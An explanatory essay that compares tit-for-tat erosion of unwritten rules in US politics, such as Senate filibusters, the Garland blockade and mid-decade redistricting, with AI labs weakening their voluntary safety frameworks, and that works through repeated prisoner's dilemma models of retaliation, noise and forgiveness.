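# Tit-for-tat norm erosion between institutions as a model for competition between AI labs

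## Unwritten rules in politics and safety promises in AI

In 2016 the Republican majority in the United States Senate refused to give a hearing to Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee, and kept the seat open until another president could fill it. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its promise to pause work on more powerful models whenever suitable safeguards were not ready. Neither step required breaking a law. The law professors Fishkin and Pozen, in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018), call the Garland blockade a classic example of constitutional hardball. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* described the pause as the company's "core commitment".

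In tit-for-tat norm erosion, one party breaks a rule that no court enforces, its rival responds with a breach of its own, and after enough rounds both have fewer rules than either wanted. Political scientists and lawyers have studied this mostly in legislatures. AI companies also compete hard under rules that are mostly voluntary, and they have loosened several of them since 2023. This raises the questions of which mechanisms that wear down political rules also weaken the companies' safety promises, and what has reversed such declines between parties, hostile states or competing firms.

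### Norms, forbearance and hardball

A norm is a rule of conduct that rivals follow even though no court or other authority enforces it. Constitutional lawyers call the norms of government "conventions". In Fishkin and Pozen's account, conventions develop without legislation, and officials follow them regularly and out of a sense of obligation. Judges do not enforce them directly, so compliance depends mainly on the political consequences of a breach, along with officials' own consciences.

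These norms often keep politicians from using their legal powers. An American president can pardon almost anyone. A president whose party controls Congress can enlarge the Supreme Court and fill the new seats with allies, and the Senate can reject every cabinet nominee. In an essay for the AFT, an American teachers' union, the political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt use the word forbearance for leaving such powers unused. A party shows forbearance because it counts on its rivals to do the same.

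Levitsky and Ziblatt pair forbearance with mutual toleration, which means accepting that one's opponents are loyal citizens with an equal right to govern. In their account, forbearance erodes when toleration is lost, because a party that sees its opponents as a mortal threat will be tempted to use every power it has to keep them out of office.

The constitutional lawyer Mark Tushnet named the opposite of forbearance in *Constitutional Hardball* (2004). Hardball consists of political moves that existing constitutional doctrine fairly clearly allows, but that conflict with understandings so basic that nobody had thought to write them down. Its practitioners see themselves as "playing for keeps" because they expect defeat to set their cause back badly, perhaps permanently. Tushnet ties the practice to moments when politicians see a chance to transform the constitutional order permanently. Later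 writers have used the term more loosely, for legal or arguably legal moves that break with established practice to gain a lasting advantage.

The Garland case fits even the narrow version fairly well. The Senate has no clear legal duty to act promptly on a nominee. But Levitsky and Ziblatt point out that since 1866, every president who had the chance to fill a Supreme Court vacancy before the election of a successor had been able to do so, though not always on the first attempt. The seat at stake was also a lifetime appointment.

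### Frontier labs and their safety frameworks

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, with xAI and Meta close behind. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

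Most frameworks consist mainly of if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form, which is that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as a filter on its answers or a limit on who gets access. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through one case in detail.

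The feared capability, or "tripwire", is coaching a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon well enough to give the attempt a substantial chance of success. Labs can't run that experiment, so they begin with a cheap test that is deliberately easier than the real task, such as a set of questions on laboratory biology. If the model does worse than a person working without a model, it is probably far from the tripwire and the lab changes nothing. If the model does well, the lab moves to a more expensive test. It might recruit people with no relevant training, have them attempt laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, and compare those who can consult the model with those who have only search engines and textbooks.

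If the volunteers with the model get much further, the lab treats the tripwire as near. That is enough to trigger the "then" half of the commitment, because a commitment can include a buffer that makes it take effect early. From that point, the lab may offer the model only in a form that reliably stops even a determined person from extracting the dangerous advice. This requires defences against jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to abandon its refusals. The lab must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A lab that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

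A lab has more money at stake when it pauses training than when it adds a filter. A filter costs money to build and annoys some customers, but a pause gives rivals time to gain ground. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first.

Even so, frameworks spread quickly. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, following a concept that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced that year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to write a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks and thirteen signatories that still had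 to write one. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve frameworks.

In December 2025, METR still counted twelve companies with published frameworks, although four more companies had signed the Seoul text by then, bringing the total to twenty. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR does not count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had published nothing. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

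These documents are norms only in a loose sense, since they are written down and each lab writes its own. A Senate convention belongs to both parties, and neither can amend it alone. Both kinds of rule lack an enforcer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that no institution can compel a frontier lab to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises at Seoul but said they would need regulation behind them. Turning a norm into a binding legal rule in this way is called codification. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, later blamed the labs for the lack of codification, telling Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed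 to make their promises law.

### Breaking a law, breaking a norm, changing a rule

California's Senate Bill 53 has since codified some safety promises by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This makes it more important to distinguish three acts that commentators tend to call "breaking a promise".

A lab's framework might promise to test every new model for weapons advice before release. If the lab skips the test and releases a model anyway, and no statute covers the matter, it breaks a norm, and only its critics, staff and customers can penalize it. If the lab is a large developer under the California law, the same omission breaks a law. But the lab can also publish a new version of its framework without the promise and then release the model untested, in which case it has openly changed a rule. The California law lets a lab rewrite much of its framework,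 but requires it to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days of a material change.

Anthropic made its February 2026 change openly, and some critics gave it credit for that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a company not ready to keep a commitment shows more integrity by officially ending it than by silently breaking it later. He thought quietly altering the policy just before a release was even worse.

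Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across successive versions of the labs' frameworks and checked whether a reader of the lab's own account of each revision would learn of each material change. On a strict reading, 64% of the changes were silent. The figure was 30% on a lenient reading, which gives the lab credit for mentioning the general class of commitment. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings did (70% against 52%). A language model did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. They also depend heavily on what counts as telling people. Still, a good share of rule changes at the labs fall somewhere between an open amendment and a quiet breach.

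Vague wording also makes breaches harder to identify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them. The Garland blockade was easy to see, but a lab will struggle to respond to a rival's broken commitment if it can't tell that the commitment was broken.

### Retaliation and matching

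Retaliation is a breach meant to penalize the party that broke the rule first. When President Trump nominated Neil Gorsuch to the seat Garland had not received, Senate Democrats filibustered the nomination to retaliate against the Republicans who had blocked Garland. The filibuster lets a minority of senators block a vote by refusing to end debate, and senators had very rarely used it against a Supreme Court nominee. Republicans responded by changing the Senate's rules so that a simple majority could confirm a justice, as Democrats had done for other nominations in 2013.

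Matching is lowering one's own standard because a rival's is lower, whether or not this hurts the rival. OpenAI's April 2025 framework provides for matching in advance. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), the framework allows the company's chief executive to deploy more dangerous capabilities than it otherwise encourages, especially if other developers do so. A chief executive who used that permission would be trying to avoid a burden that competitors had dropped, not to punish them.

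One way to tell retaliation from competitive matching is to ask whether the act would still make sense if the rival never found out about it. Democrats would have had no reason to filibuster Gorsuch if Republicans could not have known about it. A lab that drops a slow round of testing because its competitor does none saves the same number of weeks whether or not the competitor notices. Matching may well hurt the rival by removing its advantage, but that harm is a side effect.

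Retaliation and matching also end differently. Retaliation can stop when the offender returns to the rule and the injured side is satisfied. Matching does not arise from a grievance, so it continues for as long as the lower standard gives labs an advantage, and an apology from the lab that lowered its standard first would not end it.

Tit-for-tat is strictly a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. It can describe either kind of conduct. Tushnet recommended it to Democrats in a 2018 blog post as the only reasonable reply to opponents who were breaking norms. The phrase also suggests two equal offenders, which Fishkin and Pozen dispute. They argue that since the mid-1990s Republican officials have played hardball more often and more intensely than Democratic ones, and that stories of mutual escalation hide this. An escalation spiral, in which each breach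 provokes another at least as serious, can occur between very unequal parties.

### Who has compared the two

Nobody appears to have compared political norm erosion with the conduct of AI labs at length. Journalists have used some of the same vocabulary. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says in one sentence that when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Anyone who wants the full comparison has to assemble it from separate literatures on constitutional law, game theory, arms control and industrial self-regulation, and from the labs' own documents.

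Economists usually model competition between the labs as a race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving early helps a lab win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. A lab that holds back alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. In a model summarised by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Wioletta Dziuda finds that more firms make the race riskier, though a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower pace. These models help explain how labs match each other's pace, but the first holds each lab's share constant over time, so it has no rounds in which one lab breaks a promise and another responds.

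*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with how rules erode. Its central idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had seen its seals erode on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same drift in frontier labs, where each release without disaster is used to justify the next.

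In their account, competition puts pressure on the schedule, but the drift happens inside one organisation, without bad faith and without a rival breaking a norm first. This is a serious alternative explanation for what the labs have done since 2023. If a lab's standards slipped because nothing had gone wrong yet, a rival's return to stricter rules would not by itself restore them.

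## When the threat of retaliation keeps a rule and when it destroys it

The drift that Barkett and colleagues describe can happen inside a single lab, but retaliation requires at least two parties who watch each other. Their readiness to retaliate can either keep both following a rule or lead both to abandon it. Game theorists study when each outcome occurs using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

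### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For two political parties, cooperating could stand for forbearance and defecting for hardball. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R (3 points). If both defect, each gets the punishment P (1 point). If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T (5 points) and the other gets the "sucker's payoff" S (0 points).

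In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In a game of many rounds, a player can punish a defection later, but this threat doesn't sustain cooperation if both players know which round will be the last. Both will defect in that round because no punishment can follow. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this argument backward induction, and adds that people in long games mostly ignore it until the final few rounds. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that after every round there is a fixed probability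 w of another one. w can also stand for patience, meaning how much a player values the next round's points compared with this round's.

Suppose one player uses tit-for-tat. Because tit-for-tat responds only to the last move, the opponent has just three plans worth comparing. Always cooperating earns R every round, worth R/(1 − w) in total. Always defecting earns T once and P from then on, worth T + wP/(1 − w). Alternating, by defecting in one round and cooperating while being punished in the next, earns T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²).

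Steady cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

It does at least as well as alternating defection when

R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Tit-for-tat holds only if w meets both conditions, so at these payoffs the chance of another round must be at least 2/3. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proved the general version, which Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, restates. At w = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points and permanent defection 6.5, but alternating is worth about 7.8. A probability of 2/3 means a game of only three rounds on average, so the threat works even with a fairly short future. It has much less hold on politicians who expect their next defeat to be permanent, like the hardball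 players in Tushnet's account, because their w is low. (With more than two players, a punishing defection also hits bystanders, which makes the threat harder to aim.)

A harsher threat can sustain cooperation even when players care less about the future. Grim Trigger cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever. An opponent can't exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, so w, the weight of the next move relative to the current one, only has to reach 1/2. Axelrod notes that no strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower w, but he thinks most players would be ill-advised to use Grim Trigger.

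### Axelrod's tournaments

His reasons come largely from two computer tournaments he ran around 1980. The calculation above applies when a player knows the opponent is using tit-for-tat. Axelrod wanted to know how to play against an opponent whose strategy is unknown, so he invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game.

Fourteen programs entered Axelrod's first tournament. Each played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. According to *Divide-and-conquer Tournament on Social Networks*, each match lasted 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times. Tit-for-tat had the highest average score. Axelrod then circulated the results and held a second tournament, open to the wider public. Tit-for-tat also won that one, which had 62 entries and matches of uncertain length.

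*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists the five properties that Axelrod credited for tit-for-tat's success. It was "nice" (never the first to defect), it punished defection at once, and it returned to cooperation as soon as the opponent did. It was also simple enough for others to understand, and it did not try to beat its opponent. It can't outscore an opponent in any match, because it defects only after the other side has done so. It won by reaching good joint results with many different programs.

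Grim Trigger was also nice, but it finished seventh of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, the lowest of the 39 nice entries. Many programs defected occasionally to test whether opponents would retaliate. Against Grim Trigger, one such test led to mutual defection for the rest of the match. Permanent retaliation was the most severe threat available, but Grim Trigger could not announce it in advance, so opponents learned of it only after setting it off.

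Later work has weakened tit-for-tat's reputation. Knight and colleagues got the surviving code from Axelrod's second tournament running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. A more elaborate variant that had ways to escape repeated retaliation won 31%, so a different program might well have won the original tournament if the random numbers had been different. Programs also cooperated unusually often, 75% of the time, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and written programs that worked well with tit-for-tat.

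In a larger field of 272 strategies, tit-for-tat did not reach the top sixteen, and automatically trained programs took most of those places. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a contest among 176 strategies in which tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament and concluded that the result depended on its design, the measure of success and the exact payoffs. When they split the original entrants into random groups and had the group winners play a final, two programs that had ranked below tit-for-tat did considerably better than it.

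These findings count against tit-for-tat as general advice, but they do not change the threshold of 2/3, which depends only on the payoffs and on the opponent playing tit-for-tat. A more serious problem for keeping a rule by retaliation is that both the threshold and the original tournaments assume that nobody makes a mistake.

### What one mistake does

Suppose that players A and B both use tit-for-tat and that A defects by accident in round 2.

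| Round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects (by mistake) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4 they swap roles, and they keep swapping until another error occurs. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but the retaliation continues because each answers every defection with exactly one of its own.

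A second mistake can end the echo or make it worse. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both cooperate from then on. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both defect and get 1 point each per round until a third mistake.

The long-run average follows from the way the moves copy each other. A's move in round 3 copies B's move in round 2, which copied A's move in round 1. The game therefore consists of two separate chains of copying, one running A, B, A, B and the other B, A, B, A. If each move has a small probability e of coming out wrong, then the chance that a chain shows cooperation in round n is

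1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2e)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, so each chain ends up cooperating half the time. Since the chains never affect each other, the four possible outcomes of a round become equally likely, and the average payoff approaches

(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

In the long run, two players who tossed coins would do just as well as two tit-for-tat players. The error rate e affects only how fast the average payoff falls to that level. With one error in every hundred moves, the expected payoff is about 2.9 points in the tenth round, 2.6 in the fiftieth and 2.27 in the two-hundredth. With one error in a thousand, it is still 2.8 in the two-hundredth round. Molander's (1985) claim in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise therefore holds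 for long relationships, but players in a short relationship with rare errors lose little.

Knight and colleagues also reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would flip. Cooperation across the field fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They point out that this test is a bit unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

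In politics, a cycle of retaliation can start without any accident if the two sides disagree about what counts as a breach. The Bulwark's *How Tit-for-Tat Game Theory Hacked Politics* applies this to judicial nominations. Democrats saw the blockade of Merrick Garland's Supreme Court nomination as cheating that deserved punishment, while Republicans saw it as fair punishment for Democratic breaches going back to the defeat of Robert Bork's nomination. Each side could believe it was playing tit-for-tat honestly and still keep finding breaches to punish.

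### Generosity and contrition

One of the two main ways game theorists have found to repair tit-for-tat is generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, but after a defection forgives with some probability and retaliates otherwise. The more often it forgives, the sooner a cycle of retaliation ends. But if it forgives too often, an opponent can profit by defecting on purpose.

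Molander calculated how generous a player can safely be. In a game with no foreseeable end, the limit is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first term comes from an opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperation. The opponent gains T − R, or 2 points, by defecting, then loses R − S, or 3 points, in the next round unless the generous player forgives. The expected loss, 3 × (1 − g), must be at least 2 to offset the gain, so g can be at most 1/3. The second term comes from an opponent who always defects and averages 1 + 4g points a round. This is no more than the 3 points from cooperation only if g is at most 1/2. Both conditions hold only if g is at most 1/3. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use the same figure when they describe generous tit-for-tat as answering only two-thirds of defections.

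Between two such players, a mistaken defection leads to two further defections on average, and the chance that it leads to ten or more is under 2%. Players can forgive less when the future is shorter. When w is below 1, the limit on forgiveness becomes 1 − 2/(3w), which is about 26% at w = 0.9. At w = 2/3 the limit is zero, because retaliating against every defection is then only just enough to deter it.

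Generosity also does badly in a population of defectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations from 1992 in which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let strategies multiply in proportion to their scores. Permanent defection usually took over unless the starting population included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat. A small group of these players survived while the defectors drove out the strategies they exploited, then spread at the defectors' expense. Once the defectors had gone, generous tit-for-tat replaced them. In these simulations, strict retaliation was necessary to get cooperation started, but a more forgiving strategy was better at maintaining it. Their later simulations, which allowed a wider range of strategies, mostly favoured a different one, so the winner depends on which strategies are included.

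The other repair, contrite tit-for-tat, makes the player who made the mistake responsible for restoring cooperation. The economist Robert Sugden proposed it in 1986, and it depends on each player's "standing". Players are in good standing if they cooperated in the last round, or if they defected because they were provoked, meaning that they were in good standing at the time and their opponent was not. Any other defection puts them in bad standing. A contrite player cooperates unless provoked.

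If A defects by mistake in round 2, A loses good standing. In round 3, B defects as punishment and keeps good standing, while A cooperates and accepts the loss. Both are then in good standing and cooperate in round 4. Each player earns 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, each would have lost half a point per round on average until the next mistake.

Contrition works only if both players know who did wrong. Boerlijst and colleagues traced what happens when one contrite player wrongly believes that the other has defected. The mistaken player punishes an innocent opponent. The opponent sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it in turn, which seems to confirm the original suspicion. The two then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round, just as ordinary tit-for-tat players do when they echo each other's defections.

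In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) added random errors to the field from Axelrod's second tournament. They tested generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. Both versions of tit-for-tat did well, but Pavlov did not. Generosity was highly effective against opponents that could not handle errors. When opponents had adapted to errors, contrition restored cooperation even faster.

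That difference arises partly because contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes. If an ordinary tit-for-tat player accidentally defects against a contrite one, the contrite player retaliates, the other copies the retaliation, and the echo starts anyway. A generous player eventually lets a defection pass, whoever made the first mistake. Generosity is therefore better suited to disputes like the one over judicial nominations, where each party is sure it was provoked and so sees nothing to be contrite about.

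### When one side has less to fear

So far, the players have been able to hurt each other equally. In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine built a formal model of what happens when one can hurt the other more. They ask why a party that wants to stay in power would ever leave a legal way of tilting elections unused. The University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* gives their answer as "fear of revenge".

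In the model, a constitution forbids some ways of holding on to power but leaves others open. In the United States, for example, a party can't cancel an election, but if it controls a state's government, it can often draw electoral districts to its own advantage (gerrymandering), require photo identification at the polls or bar people with past felony convictions from voting. Such measures win seats, but they also encourage the other party to do the same wherever it holds power.

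If mutual restraint breaks down, each party tilts the rules in its own favour as far as the law allows. The legal limits therefore determine how much each would suffer in an all-out contest, which each weighs against the benefits of continued restraint. When the limits are about the same for both, each can threaten the other with serious harm, so both hold back. When the law gives one party much more room, that party can gain a lot from tilting the rules and has little to fear from the response, so deterrence fails even if the weaker party would retaliate against every breach.

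The earlier payoffs can illustrate this, although Helmke and colleagues' model is not a prisoner's dilemma with these numbers. Suppose that one breach leads to permanent hardball by both sides. If the law limits both parties equally, each then gets 1 point a round, and by the earlier formula, (T − R)/(T − P), restraint holds if w is at least 1/2. If the favoured party instead gets 2.5 points under mutual hardball, because its opponent can do so little to it, it will hold back only if w is at least 2/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8. If it gets 3 points or more, no w below 1 is high enough, and even a very patient party will break the rule. The weaker party may want restraint more than ever, but it can't maintain it alone. *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine, 2022) notes that forbearance needs both parties, so one party's defection is enough to bring on hardball.

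Helmke and colleagues trace unequal limits to two conditions that must occur together. Some social groups must be easier targets for legal manipulation than others, and those groups must vote heavily for one party. Black and Hispanic voters, for example, face greater obstacles than white voters when a state tightens identification rules or bars people with felony convictions from voting. If both parties drew equally on these groups, neither would gain much by passing such rules. Because most of these voters support Democrats, Republicans gain more from restrictions and have less to fear from similar measures in return. Similarly, when districts are drawn, urban voters are easier than rural voters to pack into a few overwhelmingly one-sided seats, which gave Republicans an advantage as cities grew more Democratic and the countryside more Republican.

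The model also assumes that parties largely obey the constitution and the courts, so it does not cover coups or cancelled elections. It explains restraint without the sense of obligation that Fishkin and Pozen count as part of a convention. In the model, a party that cares only about power will still respect a norm as long as retaliation would hurt it enough.

For evidence, Helmke and colleagues studied gerrymandering and voting rules in the United States since the civil rights era. Their state-level data show that the two parties' legal opportunities to tilt elections have become less equal in recent decades, and that the parties' conduct has diverged as well. Helmke and Paine add that congressional district maps were largely neutral between the parties from the 1970s to the 2000s. The Senate has over-represented small states since the 1790s, but this has not always favoured one party. It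 tilted towards Republicans as rural and urban voters sorted into opposite parties. The relevant parts of the constitution hardly changed over this period, but the parties' supporters did, as the model predicts.

This evidence suggests, but does not show, that fear of retaliation restrained the parties earlier. The parties could have come to differ in both their opportunities and their behaviour for other reasons, such as a change in what each party's activists or donors demanded. Helmke and colleagues say they are not trying to rule out every alternative explanation.

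An imbalance in one institution can also weaken restraint in others. Helmke and Paine point out that the Senate's tilt carries over into the Electoral College, which gives each state as many votes as it has members of Congress, and into the federal courts, whose judges the Senate confirms. A party with an advantage in one institution can use it to gain power in others, which leaves its opponent with fewer ways to retaliate. They caution against overstating this, noting that Democrats held a slim Senate majority when they wrote.

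Generosity and contrition can end a cycle of retaliation between equals, but they do little about this kind of breakdown. The favoured party's breach is neither a mistake nor a response to one, so forgiving it only makes the next breach less risky. Restoring deterrence would mean narrowing what the law allows or making its limits more equal. Helmke and colleagues consider both difficult in the United States, where constitutional amendments are hard to pass and the Supreme Court's majority has repeatedly declined to intervene over voting rights or unfair districts.

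## How rule-breaking escalated in the United States Congress and the states

Fear of revenge should restrain parties most when each can hurt the other about equally. The parties in the United States Senate seem to be in this position because control changes hands often. A majority that strips the minority of its rights can expect to miss them a few years later. Both parties have still taken rights from the minority, in a series of moves from 2003 to 2025. State legislatures then escalated faster, over the maps for elections to the House of Representatives.

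### Senate confirmations from 2003 to 2025

The Senate confirms judges and senior officials by a simple majority. Until 2013, however, it took 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on a nomination, so 41 opponents could block a nominee with a filibuster. Fishkin and Pozen describe an early case from 1968, when Republicans and conservative Democrats filibustered President Johnson's choice for chief justice, Abe Fortas, and Johnson withdrew the nomination. Richard Nixon won the presidency that autumn and filled the post.

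In 2003 Democrats, then in the minority, filibustered Miguel Estrada, President George W. Bush's nominee to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 6 March, 55 senators voted to end debate, five fewer than the 60 needed. Democrats said that Estrada would not answer questions about his legal views and that the administration was withholding memos he had written as a government lawyer. Republicans said that a nominee with majority support deserved a vote. Estrada withdrew in September, and Democrats blocked several other appeals court nominees in the same way. In 2005 the Republican leader, Bill Frist, threatened to abolish filibusters of judicial nominees, but fourteen senators from both parties prevented this by agreeing to a truce.

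By 2013 the parties had swapped roles. Republicans filibustered three of President Obama's nominees to the same Washington court in under three weeks, arguing that it had too little work to need more judges. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, replied that half of all filibusters of nominees in the country's history had come under Obama. On 21 November 2013 he used the procedure Frist had threatened to use, which senators call the "nuclear option".

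The procedure bypasses the Senate's written rules, under which ending debate on a rule change can take a two-thirds vote. Reid raised a point of order that a simple majority could end debate on any nomination except to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer applied the written rule and ruled against him. Reid appealed, and the Senate overturned the ruling 52 to 48. The Senate treats such a vote as binding precedent, so 51 votes are enough in practice even though the written rule still requires 60. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, told Democrats they would regret it, perhaps sooner than they thought.

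McConnell led the Senate majority when Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, and he said that voters should decide in November who would fill the seat. Some of his colleagues went further. Shortly before the election, Senator John McCain promised that Republicans would unite against anyone Hillary Clinton nominated, though he partly took this back. Fishkin and Pozen call the Democrats' first response to the blockade of Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland, muted. Obama did not appoint Garland during a Senate recess or claim that the Senate, by failing to act, had given up its right to refuse.

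Democrats filibustered Neil Gorsuch's nomination a year later. On 6 April 2017 the Senate voted 55 to 45 to end debate, five votes short of the 60 needed. Republicans then repeated Reid's procedure, again by 52 to 48, so that a simple majority could end debate on Supreme Court nominations.

Democrats could no longer block nominees outright, but they could use up the Senate's time, because the rules allowed up to 30 more hours of debate on each nominee even after a vote to end it. Republicans complained that Democrats were insisting on those hours for nominees hardly anyone opposed. In April 2019 Republicans used the procedure again to cut the limit to two hours for district judges and most executive posts below the cabinet. Democrats objected that Republicans had themselves stalled Obama's nominees and were now rushing to fill the vacancies.

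The most recent round came in 2025. Democrats refused to allow any of President Trump's civilian nominees the quick, uncontested votes that the Senate had long used for minor posts. They said that the nominees were unfit and that the times were not normal. Republicans said that no earlier president had faced such treatment. In September they changed the precedent again so that the Senate could confirm lower-ranking executive nominees in groups. It approved 48 people in one vote that month and 107 in another in October. Republicans had adapted the group votes from a 2023 Democratic proposal, which would have limited each group to ten.

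### Redrawing the House in mid-decade

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. According to Ballotpedia's *Redistricting ahead of the 2026 elections*, only two states redrew theirs voluntarily mid-decade between 1970 and 2025. Texas was one of them, and Tushnet counted its 2003 attempt among his original examples of hardball.

In the summer of 2025 Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw the state's congressional map again, to give the party a chance at five more seats. The state's governor cited a Justice Department letter that called some existing districts racially discriminatory. Democratic legislators left Texas to deny the state house the attendance it needed to vote, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, offered to leave his own state's map alone if Texas stopped. Texas passed its new map in August. In November, 64% of California's voters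 approved the Election Rigging Response Act, which adopted a map designed to win Democrats five seats.

The following table gives the gains each party hoped for, according to a June 2026 Associated Press count (Lieb, 2026, *Republicans won the redistricting battle*).

| State | Map adopted | Intended gain | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | August 2025 | 5 Republican | The US Supreme Court let Texas use it |
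| Missouri | September 2025 | 1 Republican | Courts kept it out of the 2026 election, and voters then rejected it |
| North Carolina | October 2025 | 1 Republican | In use |
| Ohio | October 2025 | 2 Republican | In use; the state constitution required a redraw |
| California | November 2025 | 5 Democratic | The US Supreme Court declined to block it |
| Utah | November 2025 | 1 Democratic | A judge imposed it after striking down a Republican map |
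| Virginia | April 2026 | 4 Democratic | Virginia's Supreme Court struck it down |
| Florida | May 2026 | 4 Republican | In use |
| Tennessee | May 2026 | 1 Republican | In use |
| Louisiana | May 2026 | 1 Republican | In use |
| Alabama | June 2026 | 1 Republican | The US Supreme Court let Alabama use it |

The advantage shifted several times in the spring of 2026. On 21 April, Virginia's voters narrowly approved an amendment that let the legislature redraw the state's congressional map. The next day, Axios' *Trump's redistricting war leaves Republicans worse off* (2026) judged that Republicans were now favoured in fewer seats than if they had never started redistricting. House Democrats celebrated what their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called "maximum warfare".

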